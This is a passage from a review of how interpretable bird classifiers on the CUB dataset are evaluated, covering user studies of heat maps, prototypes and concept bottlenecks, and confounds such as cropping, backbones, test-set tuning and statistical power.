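An ordinary network classified 37.3% of the shifted test birds correctly, compared with 51.8% for the independent and joint CBMs and 50.4% for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage to species sharing attributes. Black wings, for example, appear in many types of scene, so a background predicts black wings less well than it predicts a species.

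The CBMs still did far worse than on the original photographs, where the joint model reached 80.1%. Pasting the birds onto new scenes may account for some of the drop, but much of it probably comes from attribute scores that depended on the background. The model misidentified almost half of the birds in the new scenes, even though its average attribute error only rose from about 3% to 7%.

A user would have little chance of finding the cause in the explanation. None of the 112 attributes describes the scenery, so a forest can influence the answer only by changing the scores for attributes like "black wing". The explanation would then describe the bird incorrectly and not mention the forest.

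*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) studies retraining a model after a person removes unwanted concepts from it. For Waterbirds, it adds CUB's attributes to the list of concepts, which gives the model more bird traits to use. But a person can remove the background this way only if the list includes it, and even then the remaining bird concepts may carry information about the scene.

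## Whether the explanations help people

CUB's annotations can show whether an explanation points at the right part, and edited pictures can show whether a score responds to the right trait. To find out whether the explanation helps anyone make better decisions, researchers have to give people a task. Studies on CUB have used four kinds of task.

| Task | What the participant has to say | Score from guessing |
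|---|---|---|
| Judging a prediction | Whether the model's answer is right | 50% |
| Picking the class | Which of four candidate species is the true one | 25% |
| Predicting the model | Which candidate species the model chose | 25% with four candidates |
| Learning | Which photographs show the same species | 20% with five photographs |

Someone who believes every prediction the model makes will be right as often as the model is, so a test of the first kind needs many wrong predictions. This person's balanced accuracy, the average of their scores on the model's right and wrong predictions, is 50%. Predicting the model's answer is a different skill from identifying the bird, since a person can correctly predict that the model will give a wrong answer.

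Asking people to rate explanations is easier but less informative, because ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems rather than whether it would help anyone catch a mistake. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), for example, 100 participants rated how many of the concepts in an explanation were aligned, precise and relevant.

### HIVE

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared four explanation methods on the same tasks: Grad-CAM, BagNet's heat maps, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, all on convolutional networks. Its 19 studies, some of them on ImageNet, each had 50 Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They also simplified the prototype methods. For example, participants made only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's tree, which has 511 decision points.

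| Answers on CUB | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a right prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the true species, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the true species, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Picked the model's species, model right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
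| Picked the model's species, model wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. They believed right predictions more often than wrong ones by only 5 percentage points with Grad-CAM and 3 with ProtoTree, so these explanations hardly helped them tell the two apart.

Participants did much better with Grad-CAM when they could compare the maps for four species side by side, but only if the model was right. When it was wrong, they found the model's choice 53.6% of the time and the true species 26.4% of the time, the latter being about as often as by guessing. The maps helped them see which species the model preferred, but not that it was mistaken. With BagNet, participants only had to pick the map with the most red to find the model's choice, yet they managed this just half the time, evidently because the maps for the leading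 species looked much the same.

Kim and colleagues attribute participants' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. That may be right, but their study had no group without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the explanations from a general willingness to trust software.

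Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, their ratings were practically unrelated to the model's similarity scores, with a correlation of 0.06. For ProtoPNet, where agreement would give a negative correlation, the rank correlations in the two tasks were −0.25 and −0.52. Neither was significant, but the p-values of 0.49 and 0.12 are what a calculation with only ten points would give, probably one for each prototype in an explanation. A test that small could easily miss a moderate relationship.

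Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

### Adding a group without explanations

*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) included the missing control. Its 355 lay participants for CUB, about 60 per method, each saw 30 photographs with the model's answer and confidence, and judged whether the answer was right. Before each trial, they also saw six photographs of the predicted species. Half of the predictions in the pool were wrong.

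One group of participants got no explanation. Another got up to five similar training photographs of the predicted species. Two more groups got similar photographs with boxes around the five best-matching pairs of patches, found by EMD-Corr for one group and CHM-Corr for the other. The classifier ranks the training photographs by those five pairs, so the boxes show part of how it reached its prediction. All the features came from convolutional networks.

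People's accuracy was 65.5% without an explanation and 64.8% with only similar photographs. With matching patches, it was 67.6% for EMD-Corr and 69.7% for CHM-Corr. Hiding CHM-Corr's boxes but keeping its photographs lowered accuracy to 65.7%, so the boxes seem to help.

The difference was larger for wrong predictions. Participants rejected 41.2% of them without an explanation, 33.2% with similar photographs and 53.5% with CHM-Corr. Similar photographs made people more likely to accept a wrong prediction, presumably because a wrongly predicted species usually resembles the bird. This supports the suspicion raised in HIVE. However, each group judged a different classifier's predictions, which could account for some of the gap.

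If users see only photographs of the predicted species, they can't compare it with the alternatives. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested showing one similar photograph from each of the model's five most likely species. The classifier combined a ResNet-50 with a partly transformer-based network that compares pairs of photographs. Of the 60 lay participants, 33 saw photographs of the top species only, and 27 saw one photograph from each of the five.

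| Photographs shown | Wrong predictions rejected | Right predictions accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top species only | 22.3% | 91.0% | 54.6% |
| Five likely species | 49.3% | 79.8% | 64.6% |

The 10-point improvement depends on how often the model is wrong. The model was right about half the time in the study, but it is right 88.6% of the time on the whole CUB test set. If people accepted correct predictions and rejected wrong ones at the same rates there, they would judge about 76% of predictions correctly with the mixed photographs and 83% with the top species only. Someone who accepted every prediction would score 88.6%. The mixed photographs are still the better explanation if accepting a wrong prediction is much worse than rejecting a correct one.

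The 2022 results for teams of people and models have a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues had the model classify the photographs on which its confidence was high and gave the rest to people. On CUB, this raised CHM-Corr's accuracy from 85.5% to 86.3%, but the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 87.4% without human help. Adding people changed accuracy by an average of 0.02 points across the four classifiers.

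### Letting people change the model's input

People might catch more errors if they could experiment with the model. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) let participants choose which patches CHM-Corr should use and see how its answer changed. The 18 participants, mostly graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions.

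Accuracy was 73.6% with the controls and 72.7% without them, which is not a significant difference. Participants rejected about 60% of wrong predictions either way. They trusted a wrong answer more if the model repeated it after they had changed the patches, rejecting it only 52.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% if the model switched to the right answer.

Concept bottlenecks give users a different kind of control by letting them correct a named trait. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections with a program. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested them on people. In the bird study, 342 participants tried to tell Le Conte's Sparrows from Savannah Sparrows. Depending on their group, they got no help, the model's answer, the answer with six detected traits (such as a striped chest), or the same traits with the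 option to change them. Each participant saw ten photographs, and the model was right on eight of them, which is closer to normal use than an even split of right and wrong answers.

A parallel study asked 363 people to spot fraudulent emails. Accuracy was 76% without help, 81% with the model's answer and 83% with the concepts, whether or not people could change them. The three kinds of help did not differ significantly overall. But when the model was wrong, people who saw a fixed list of concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

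Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concepts, especially editable ones, can make people more accurate than the answer alone does. This requires a task people find difficult, concepts that are easy to identify, and users who actually change them. The sparrow task fits the first two conditions better than the email task does. The effect of the third is harder to interpret because participants chose whether to use the controls, and those who did may simply have been more careful. Six traits chosen to separate two species are also far easier to check than the usual 112.

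### Prototypes that people can follow but not recognise

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE for asking people to rate similarity on a fine scale and for showing ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can cover much more than the matched region. They instead outlined the matched regions and asked Mechanical Turk workers simpler questions. They tested six prototype methods with a ResNet-18 backbone. Their results combine datasets of birds, cars, and cats and dogs, so they are not specific to CUB.

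Workers judged that 95.2% of TesNet's prototypes showed a relevant part of the subject, compared with 89.6% of ProtoTree's and 65.5% of ProtoPNet's. But they considered the prototype and the matched region similar in only 43.0% of cases for TesNet, 40.4% for ProtoPNet, and fewer for the other methods. This agrees with HIVE, and because the format was different, it is less likely that HIVE's rectangles or rating scale caused the original result.

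In the last test, workers saw a model's ten strongest prototypes, each with a class number and a relative confidence, and guessed which class the model had chosen. They were right 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and 48.8% for ProtoPool, whose prototypes belong to several classes. A worker could succeed by comparing the numbers and ignoring the pictures, which makes the high score less impressive. Davoodi and colleagues had also removed the photographs for which ten prototypes did not reproduce the model's answer. On CUB, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions.

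### Teaching people to tell species apart

An explanation might also teach people something about birds. In *Making a Bird AI Expert Work for You and Me*, Chang, Pang and colleagues (2021) looked for regions that a bird classifier attends to but a novice would overlook. They estimated the novice's attention from CUB's captions, assuming that people describe what they notice, and trained the method to find useful regions outside those the novice would notice.

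The researchers first gave 200 people 300 questions each. For each question, people saw a photograph of a bird and picked which of five other photographs showed the same species. The researchers then chose 50 of these people, with low, medium and high scores, who had made 2,407 mistakes between them. At least a day later, the 50 retried the questions they had got wrong, this time with the model's regions highlighted on the first bird.

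Participants corrected an average of 53.4% of their mistakes when three regions were highlighted. The gain was similar for weak and strong participants, but performance dropped when seven regions were highlighted. Participants corrected 47.1% of their mistakes when everything the classifier attended to was highlighted, and 40.0% when the novice's regions were highlighted.

That last figure matters because nobody retook the test without highlights. If marking what people already notice corrects 40% of mistakes, much of the improvement probably comes from trying again or looking more carefully. The special regions add about 13 percentage points to that 40%.

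Chang and colleagues also repeated questions that participants had answered correctly, but left these repeats out of the results. The 50 participants had answered 15,000 questions and got about 12,600 right. If the highlights had led them to change even a tenth of those correct answers to wrong ones, the net gain would have almost disappeared. The highlights also stayed on during the retest, so the study measured whether they help people answer questions, not whether people learn from them. A test of learning would remove the highlights and use new photographs.

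### The 33-person pilot

None of these studies used a vision transformer as the main classifier, but Tomczyk and colleagues did in a pilot that adapted HIVE's tasks. Each of the 33 participants saw explanations from Grad-CAM, two part-based transformers (ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer) and the researchers' own IsoPartFormer. Participants answered three questions per method in each of two tasks, giving 99 answers per method and task. Brackets show 95% intervals.

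| Result | Grad-CAM | ProtoViT | PDiscoFormer | IsoPartFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the true species | 40.4% [31, 49] | 39.4% [31, 46] | 25.3% [18, 33] | 43.4% [33, 53] |
| Picked the model's species | 38.4% | 46.5% | 33.3% | 51.5% |
| Judged the prediction (balanced accuracy) | 64.6% [56, 73] | 54.7% [45, 65] | 50.8% [41, 60] | 53.4% [44, 63] |

Participants did best at picking the true species and predicting the model's output with IsoPartFormer's explanations, while Grad-CAM's were clearly the best for judging whether a prediction was right. PDiscoFormer's explanations were persuasive but not useful. Participants believed 76.8% of its predictions and rejected only 24.0% of the wrong ones.

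The pilot is too small to rank the leading methods. For picking the true species, the difference between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer has a p-value of 0.02, but correcting for the three comparisons on that task would raise it to 0.06. Its p-values against Grad-CAM and ProtoViT are 0.81 and 0.65. An 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points, the size of the gap between IsoPartFormer and Grad-CAM, would require roughly 4,200 independent answers per method. Tomczyk and colleagues say a larger study is under way.

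The result for Grad-CAM also conflicts with HIVE, where participants who were shown Grad-CAM explanations judged predictions with a balanced accuracy of only 52.6%. The two studies used different networks, photographs and participants, so it is hard to say which is closer to the truth.

### Automatic scores and human results

Few studies have directly compared automatic scores with human results. Kim and colleagues did so for Grad-CAM, using the pointing game and two other measures of how well a map covers the object. The scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in a prediction and no meaningful relationship with which species they picked. Kim and colleagues note that two earlier studies of heat maps reached similar conclusions.

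The pilot allows a rough comparison of part-based methods. PDiscoFormer scores higher than ProtoViT on keypoint consistency and on how well its claimed contributions predict the effect of removing a part, but participants did better with ProtoViT on all three measures in the table. IsoPartFormer's claimed contributions predict those effects far better than either method's, yet participants were no better at judging predictions with it than with ProtoViT. The comparison covers only three methods and 33 people, so it can't settle whether either score predicts usefulness, but it provides no evidence that either does.

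A mismatch with people's judgements is less of a problem for faithfulness scores than for keypoint scores. An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be too complicated for a novice to use, whereas keypoint scores are supposed to reflect what makes sense to people. ProtoTree may be an example of such a mismatch. Huang and colleagues found that only about 17% of its prototypes were consistent, but the workers in Davoodi and colleagues' study accepted almost 90%. The two figures come from different models and partly different datasets. A prototype can also look sensible on its own while matching different parts in different photographs, which only the consistency score would detect.

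### Why birds are a special case

Kim and colleagues chose birds partly because most people can't identify the species, so participants can't ignore the explanation and use their own knowledge instead. But without that knowledge, they also can't check the explanation. If a heat map highlights a wing bar, a novice can see the wing bar but doesn't know whether a similar species has one too. An ornithologist would know, and might also reject a prediction because of the bird's habitat or the season.

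Familiarity with the subject can change the result. When Nguyen and colleagues ran their 2022 study on everyday objects from ImageNet, participants without explanations were the most accurate, at 81.6%, compared with 75.8% to 78.9% for the other groups. Part of the gap may come from the different images each group saw. But people may also gain little from seeing five more examples of an object they already recognize, and the same might be true of experienced birdwatchers looking at familiar birds.

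Knowing about AI may also help. With CHM-Corr's ordinary explanations, the machine learning students in the 2024 study rejected 60.1% of wrong predictions, while the lay participants two years earlier rejected 53.5%. None of these studies set out to recruit ornithologists. Kim and colleagues say an ideal study would ask bird experts which explanations they would choose.

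## Comparing scores and carrying them beyond birds

The accuracy a paper reports on CUB depends on how researchers prepared the photographs, which backbone they started from and how they chose their settings. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing methods. A difference between two papers' scores may therefore have little to do with the explanation methods they propose.

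### Crops and image sizes

Carretero and colleagues crop every CUB photograph to the annotated box around the bird, while Zimmermann and colleagues deliberately leave the photographs uncropped. To measure the effect of cropping, Tomczyk and colleagues trained six other methods on full photographs and again on crops that their own software placed around the bird. Every method scored higher on the crops, but the gains varied widely. ProtoPFormer rose from 84.0% to 84.7% and ProtoViT from 81.7% to 87.1%, which moved ProtoViT from 2.3 points behind ProtoPFormer to 2.4 points ahead.

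Cropping also affects keypoint consistency. The test uses a box of 72 by 72 pixels, which covers about a tenth of a 224-by-224 picture. The box is therefore about a tenth the size of the bird's bounding box when the photograph is cropped to the bird, but about a fifth when the photograph is uncropped and the bounding box fills half of it. As a result, the same prototype could pass on full photographs and fail on crops.

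Input sizes also differ. In Tomczyk and colleagues' comparison, the non-parametric prototypes use 224-pixel images, or 256 patches of 14 pixels a side, while PDiscoFormer uses 518-pixel images, or 1,369 patches. The non-parametric prototypes still score higher (89.2% against 88.8%), and might lead by more if the image sizes were equal, since Kriuk and Sobhy gained 1.7 points by doubling image width and height.

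### Backbones and pretraining

Changing the backbone can reverse a ranking of methods. With a ViT-B, SOP reached 80.5% on CUB, far behind PDiscoFormer and the non-parametric prototypes. When Tomczyk and colleagues switched all three methods to the larger ViT-g, SOP rose to 91.3% and overtook the other two, which gained less than half a point.

Pretraining data can affect accuracy more than the size of the network does. Huang and colleagues got 70.1% accuracy for ProtoTree with a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet, and 71.2% with the much deeper ResNet-152. They list 82.2% with a ResNet-50 pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs sorted by species. Depth can't explain that gain, because the ResNet-50 has fewer layers than the ResNet-152. ProtoTree's consistency was 16.4% with both the ResNet-152 and the iNaturalist network, so accuracy rose 11 points without the prototypes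 becoming more consistent.

Other comparisons have since reused these numbers. Carretero and colleagues list accuracies of 82.2% for ProtoTree and 85.5% for ProtoPool next to their own model, which has an ImageNet backbone. These accuracies match the iNaturalist results, but the paper's consistency scores match the ResNet-152 versions. Someone reading both tables would conclude that ProtoPool combines 85.5% accuracy with 35.7% consistency, even though the version with that consistency was only 81.5% accurate.

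Even an ordinary network can get different scores in different papers. A plain ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet reached 76.0% in Carretero and colleagues' experiments and 81.5% in Huang and colleagues'. Adding OPAL raised Carretero and colleagues' score to 80.7%, a large gain but still below Huang and colleagues' plain network. Carretero and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training photographs, leaving about 24 per species, which may explain part of the gap between the two plain networks.

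### Overlap with ImageNet

Caltech's warning about images shared with ImageNet also applies to any network pretrained on Flickr photographs, because CUB's pictures came from Flickr. But *A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) compared CUB with the 14.2 million images in ImageNet-21K and found only two duplicates among CUB's 11,788 photographs. Neither was among the 2,358 photographs it used for testing. Another detector might find more, since edited copies are easy to miss.

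A larger overlap would still have a small effect. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports a median overlap of 2.2% between CLIP's pretraining data and its test sets. If 2.2% of CUB's test photographs were duplicates, and a model with 90% accuracy on the rest got every duplicate right, its score would rise by about 0.2 points. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) states that duplicates don't make a comparison unfair when every network has the same pretraining.

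The number of birds in the pretraining data matters far more than whether it includes a few photographs that are also in CUB. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition* (2015) collected bird photographs from the web and removed near-duplicates of the test images. Accuracy on CUB was 84.4% after training on CUB's own photographs, 91.9% after training on the web photographs and 92.2% with both. The 92.2% is within half a point of the best 2026 result on the standard task, although the network is more than ten years older. When two methods use backbones with different pretraining, their scores may mainly reflect how many birds each backbone's data contained.

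### Settings chosen on the test set

CUB has official training and test sets but no validation set for choosing settings. Researchers who try several settings and report the best test score will overstate their method's accuracy. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and their scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as IsoPartFormer's do between training runs. The best of the ten will then beat the average by about half a point. Tomczyk and colleagues avoid this problem by using a tenth of the training photographs to choose settings, which leaves fewer for training.

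The number of prototypes is one such setting. OPAL's accuracy on CUB was 81.3% with one prototype per species, 85.2% with three, 85.6% with five and 84.5% with ten. IsoPartFormer reached 92.5% with three parts and 90.9% with twelve, but the three parts match the bird's anatomy much less closely. A method can gain accuracy by giving a coarser explanation, so a fair comparison has to include the number of parts or concepts each model uses.

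Older methods often improve when tuned properly. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) ran an automatic search over ProtoPNet's settings on uncropped CUB photographs, using up to 12 days on one graphics card for each kind of model. This tuning and a switch from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity were enough to reach the best accuracy of the time. In all six configurations tested, the cosine models beat the best Euclidean ones even before the search had improved the cosine models' settings. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) also found Euclidean prototypes the least accurate with a ResNet-50. They needed 200 passes through the training data to converge, so a short training schedule would put the original ProtoPNet at a further disadvantage.

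Huang and colleagues compared ProtoPNet and TesNet directly, using a ResNet-34. Their revisions raised ProtoPNet's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, close to TesNet's 82.8%, and made its prototypes almost as consistent as TesNet's. One of the revisions, the similarity function, came from TesNet, so tuning doesn't explain all of the improvement.

### Fair tests of localisation

Research on object localisation had a more serious version of this problem. The task is to train a network on class labels alone and then use its heat map to draw a box around the object. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) pointed out that researchers had used annotated boxes to choose their settings, which the task forbids. Choe and Oh's team allowed every method the same small set of annotated photographs for this purpose, separate from the test set. The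 five newest methods showed no major improvement over class activation mapping (CAM), the 2016 forerunner of Grad-CAM. All of them did worse than a model trained directly on those photographs.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reprints the scores for three convolutional networks. Each score is the percentage of CUB photographs on which the predicted box overlaps the annotated one by at least a required amount, averaged over three minimum levels of overlap.

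| Method | VGG | Inception | ResNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.7 | 56.7 | 63.0 | 61.1 |
| HaS | 63.7 | 53.4 | 64.7 | 60.6 |
| ACoL | 57.4 | 56.2 | 66.5 | 60.0 |
| SPG | 56.3 | 55.9 | 60.4 | 57.5 |
| ADL | 66.3 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 61.1 |
| CutMix | 62.3 | 57.5 | 62.8 | 60.8 |

ADL beats the other methods on VGG and Inception but comes last on ResNet, where ACoL wins, so a test on only one network could have put either method first. The ranking also depends on the measure. *Constrained Sampling for Class-Agnostic Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) lists an average of 70.7 for HaS and 68.8 for CAM on an older measure with a single level of strictness, the reverse of their order on the newer measure. It also lists 80.3 on the newer measure for a later method, F-CAM, so the early methods left room for improvement.

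*A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) shows how much the choice of settings can affect localization scores. With a ResNet-50, CAM scored 70.4% on CUB when the settings were chosen using annotated boxes from the test set, 69.2% using annotated boxes from separate photographs, and at most 33.0% using classification accuracy. The best settings for classifying the birds were evidently poor for locating them. Choosing settings with boxes from an automatic detector gave 68.9%, so good settings don't require human annotation. The same risk applies to keypoint and outline scores for explanations, since researchers can choose settings using CUB's annotations and then report scores on the same annotations.

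### How small a gap the test can detect

If the test photographs are a random sample, an accuracy p measured on n of them has a 95% interval of roughly

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n).

At 90% accuracy on 5,794 photographs, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 0.8 points. Results for single species are far less certain. The average species has about 29 test photographs, and *Exploiting Web Images for Fine-Grained Visual Recognition by Eliminating Noisy Samples* (2021) reports that the number ranges from 11 to 30. A model that gets 26 of 29 right could have a true accuracy from about 74% to 96%.

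The consistency score has this problem too, because it uses photographs of only one species to score each prototype. With 29 photographs, a prototype must hit the same part in at least 24 to pass. A prototype with a true hit rate of 75% should fail, but it would pass by chance in about 23% of such samples, and one with a true rate of 85% would wrongly fail in about 26%. Many of these errors cancel out over 2,000 prototypes, but the result for a single prototype near the threshold is unreliable.

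The top four methods in Carretero and colleagues' ranking on CUB are OPAL at 85.6%, ProtoPool at 85.5%, TesNet at 84.6% and PIP-Net at 84.3%. Their ordinary ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 84.2%. If each accuracy came from a separate sample of 5,794 photographs, a difference between two scores would have to be about 1.3 points to be statistically significant. OPAL's leads over ProtoPool and TesNet are smaller than this, its lead over PIP-Net is borderline, and its lead over the ordinary network is just large enough.

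These models share a test set, however, which allows a more sensitive paired test. Photographs that both models get right, or both get wrong, provide no evidence about which is better. If d is the share that exactly one of them gets right, a gap is significant when it exceeds roughly

1.96 √(d / n).

Two models with about 85% accuracy and unrelated errors would have a d of about 25%, and the threshold would stay at 1.3 points. The threshold falls to 0.8 points with a d of 10%, and to 0.6 with a d of 5%. Paired tests therefore help most when comparing two versions of the same model, which tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers can't calculate d from published accuracies, so they need each model's prediction for every photograph. Carretero and colleagues took some competitors' results from earlier papers, so a paired test against those models would require running them again.

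A paired test is unlikely to find a significant difference between OPAL and ProtoPool, because their scores differ by about six photographs. Even if the models differed on only eight photographs, with OPAL right on seven and ProtoPool on one, the exact p-value would be 0.07.

A paired test also treats the trained models as fixed, but retraining them could change their ranking. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs, two averages must differ by about 0.45 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Tomczyk and colleagues report up to three runs for their own model but only one for each competitor.

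Tests of explanations often use far fewer photographs. The background-replacement test of IsoPartFormer and its full-attention version used 200. IsoPartFormer's predictions changed on 43 of them and the full-attention version's on 37, which is too close to show a difference. Pairing can help here too. Nishankar and colleagues applied every heat-map method to the same 1,000 pictures and used statistical tests that compare the methods' ranks within each picture, so that differences in difficulty between pictures cancel out.

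### Whether the order holds elsewhere

Tomczyk and colleagues tested their model and seven competitors on eleven datasets. The table shows accuracy on six of them. NABirds has 555 bird categories, Aircraft has 100 variants, Cars has 196 models and Dogs has 120 breeds. PASCAL has 20 kinds of everyday object, with each object cropped to its annotated box. B-cos ViT is a transformer whose class score is an exact sum over pixels.

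| Method | CUB | NABirds | Aircraft | Cars | Dogs | PASCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 81.2% | 84.2% | 90.8% | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 80.4% | 84.3% | 90.8% | 81.7% | 89.9% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 76.6% | 86.1% | 90.2% | 83.8% | 94.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 88.5% | 50.6% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 86.4% |
| Non-parametric prototypes | 89.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% | 94.2% | 88.1% | 96.8% |
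| SOP | 80.5% | 87.6% | 60.4% | 14.6% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| B-cos ViT | 75.1% | 67.6% | 59.2% | 72.7% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| IsoPartFormer (ViT-g) | 91.9% | 93.7% | 91.5% | 93.3% | 90.4% | 93.6% |

The two best methods on CUB do well on every dataset, although the non-parametric prototypes overtake IsoPartFormer on Cars and PASCAL. The order of the other methods varies a lot between datasets. Among the seven competitors, the rank correlation with CUB is 0.71 for NABirds and 0.74 for Cars, but only 0.43 for PASCAL, 0.36 for Aircraft and 0.11 for Dogs. These correlations are rough because they are based on only seven methods, but the order on CUB was clearly a poor predictor of the order on Dogs.

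PDiscoFormer ranks second among the competitors on CUB but last on Aircraft, with 50.6% accuracy. Tomczyk and colleagues attribute the low Aircraft score to its training recipe, which keeps the backbone frozen. When they retrained the last layers with the parts isolated, accuracy on Aircraft rose to 84.7%. Finding shared parts evidently works on aircraft, but the frozen features need adapting. There was little reason to suspect this from the results on birds.

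The ranking of methods also changes between datasets in Carretero and colleagues' comparison. ProtoPool is second of nine prototype methods on CUB but eighth on both Dogs and a dataset of pet breeds. ProtoTree scores 82.2% on CUB and 17.5% on flowers. Pretraining on wildlife photographs may have raised both methods' scores on CUB.

It is harder to check whether explanation scores hold for other datasets. Of the five datasets Carretero and colleagues used, only CUB has the part annotations needed to measure consistency and stability, and they warn against generalising from it. Huang and colleagues also tested their model on PartImageNet, which has part outlines, but few datasets have even those.

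Tests that need no annotations are easier to repeat on other datasets. Tomczyk and colleagues repeated their part-removal test on three more. On CUB, the isolated model's rank correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.31 for the full-attention version. It was also higher on Aircraft (0.81 vs. 0.37), Cars (0.88 vs. 0.60) and STL-10, which has ten everyday classes (0.92 vs. 0.27). The advantage of isolation therefore isn't specific to birds.

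Carretero and colleagues measured how often a class's prototypes peak in the same place, on a scale from 0% (all in different cells) to 100% (all in one). Removing the competition between OPAL's channels raised this measure from 1.7% to 77.3% on CUB and from 1.0% to 93.2% on the pets. Accuracy on the pets also rose slightly, from 92.8% to 93.2%, so choosing by accuracy on that dataset would have favored the version with nearly useless prototypes.

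### What makes birds easy to explain

A CUB photograph usually shows one large bird near the middle, so the subject is easy to find. Tomczyk and colleagues' software outlines the bird without using annotations. Its outlines had an average IoU of 0.78 with the annotated ones, and the IoU fell below 0.5 on only 1.1% of the test photographs. On a subset of ImageNet, where pictures often contain several objects, the average was 0.59. In one case, the software outlined a sofa instead of the annotated chair beside it. The explanation could still describe the model's computation accurately, but it would be about the sofa rather than the chair.

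Birds also share an anatomy, so it makes sense to ask whether a prototype stays on the same part across photographs. A bus and a bottle have no common set of parts. Flowers do, but a flower may have many identical petals, so a particular petal can't be matched to one in another photograph.

CUB also had a ready vocabulary, because birdwatchers had named the traits that separate species. Someone building a concept bottleneck for furniture would first have to decide which traits matter and what to call them, and testing a concept model on CUB doesn't cover that step.

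### The case for a common benchmark

Annotations like CUB's take a lot of work. Five workers marking 15 parts on each of 11,788 photographs made about 884,000 judgements, and labelling the birds' traits required more. Few groups could repeat this for each new method. Without a shared dataset, most would probably go back to showing a few well-chosen pictures.

A shared dataset also makes it easier to find mistakes. Because the dataset already had keypoints, Huang and colleagues could show that most of ProtoPNet's prototypes were inconsistent. Tomczyk and colleagues could isolate the regions of six published classifiers because all six worked on the same birds. Over years of use, researchers also found faults in the dataset itself, including wrong labels.

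Researchers have been adapting their methods to the same 5,794 test photographs since 2011, even when no single group tunes on them. Zimmermann and colleagues describe CUB and Stanford Cars as the default datasets for the kind of problem they study. Anderson and colleagues partly addressed this for accuracy by collecting iCub100, a second test set with 19,698 photographs of the same 200 species. At 90% accuracy, its sampling error is about plus or minus 0.4 points, half that of the original, and a method tuned too closely to the old photographs should do worse on the new ones. But the new photographs don't have CUB's keypoint and attribute annotations, so tests of explanations that need them still depend on the original set.
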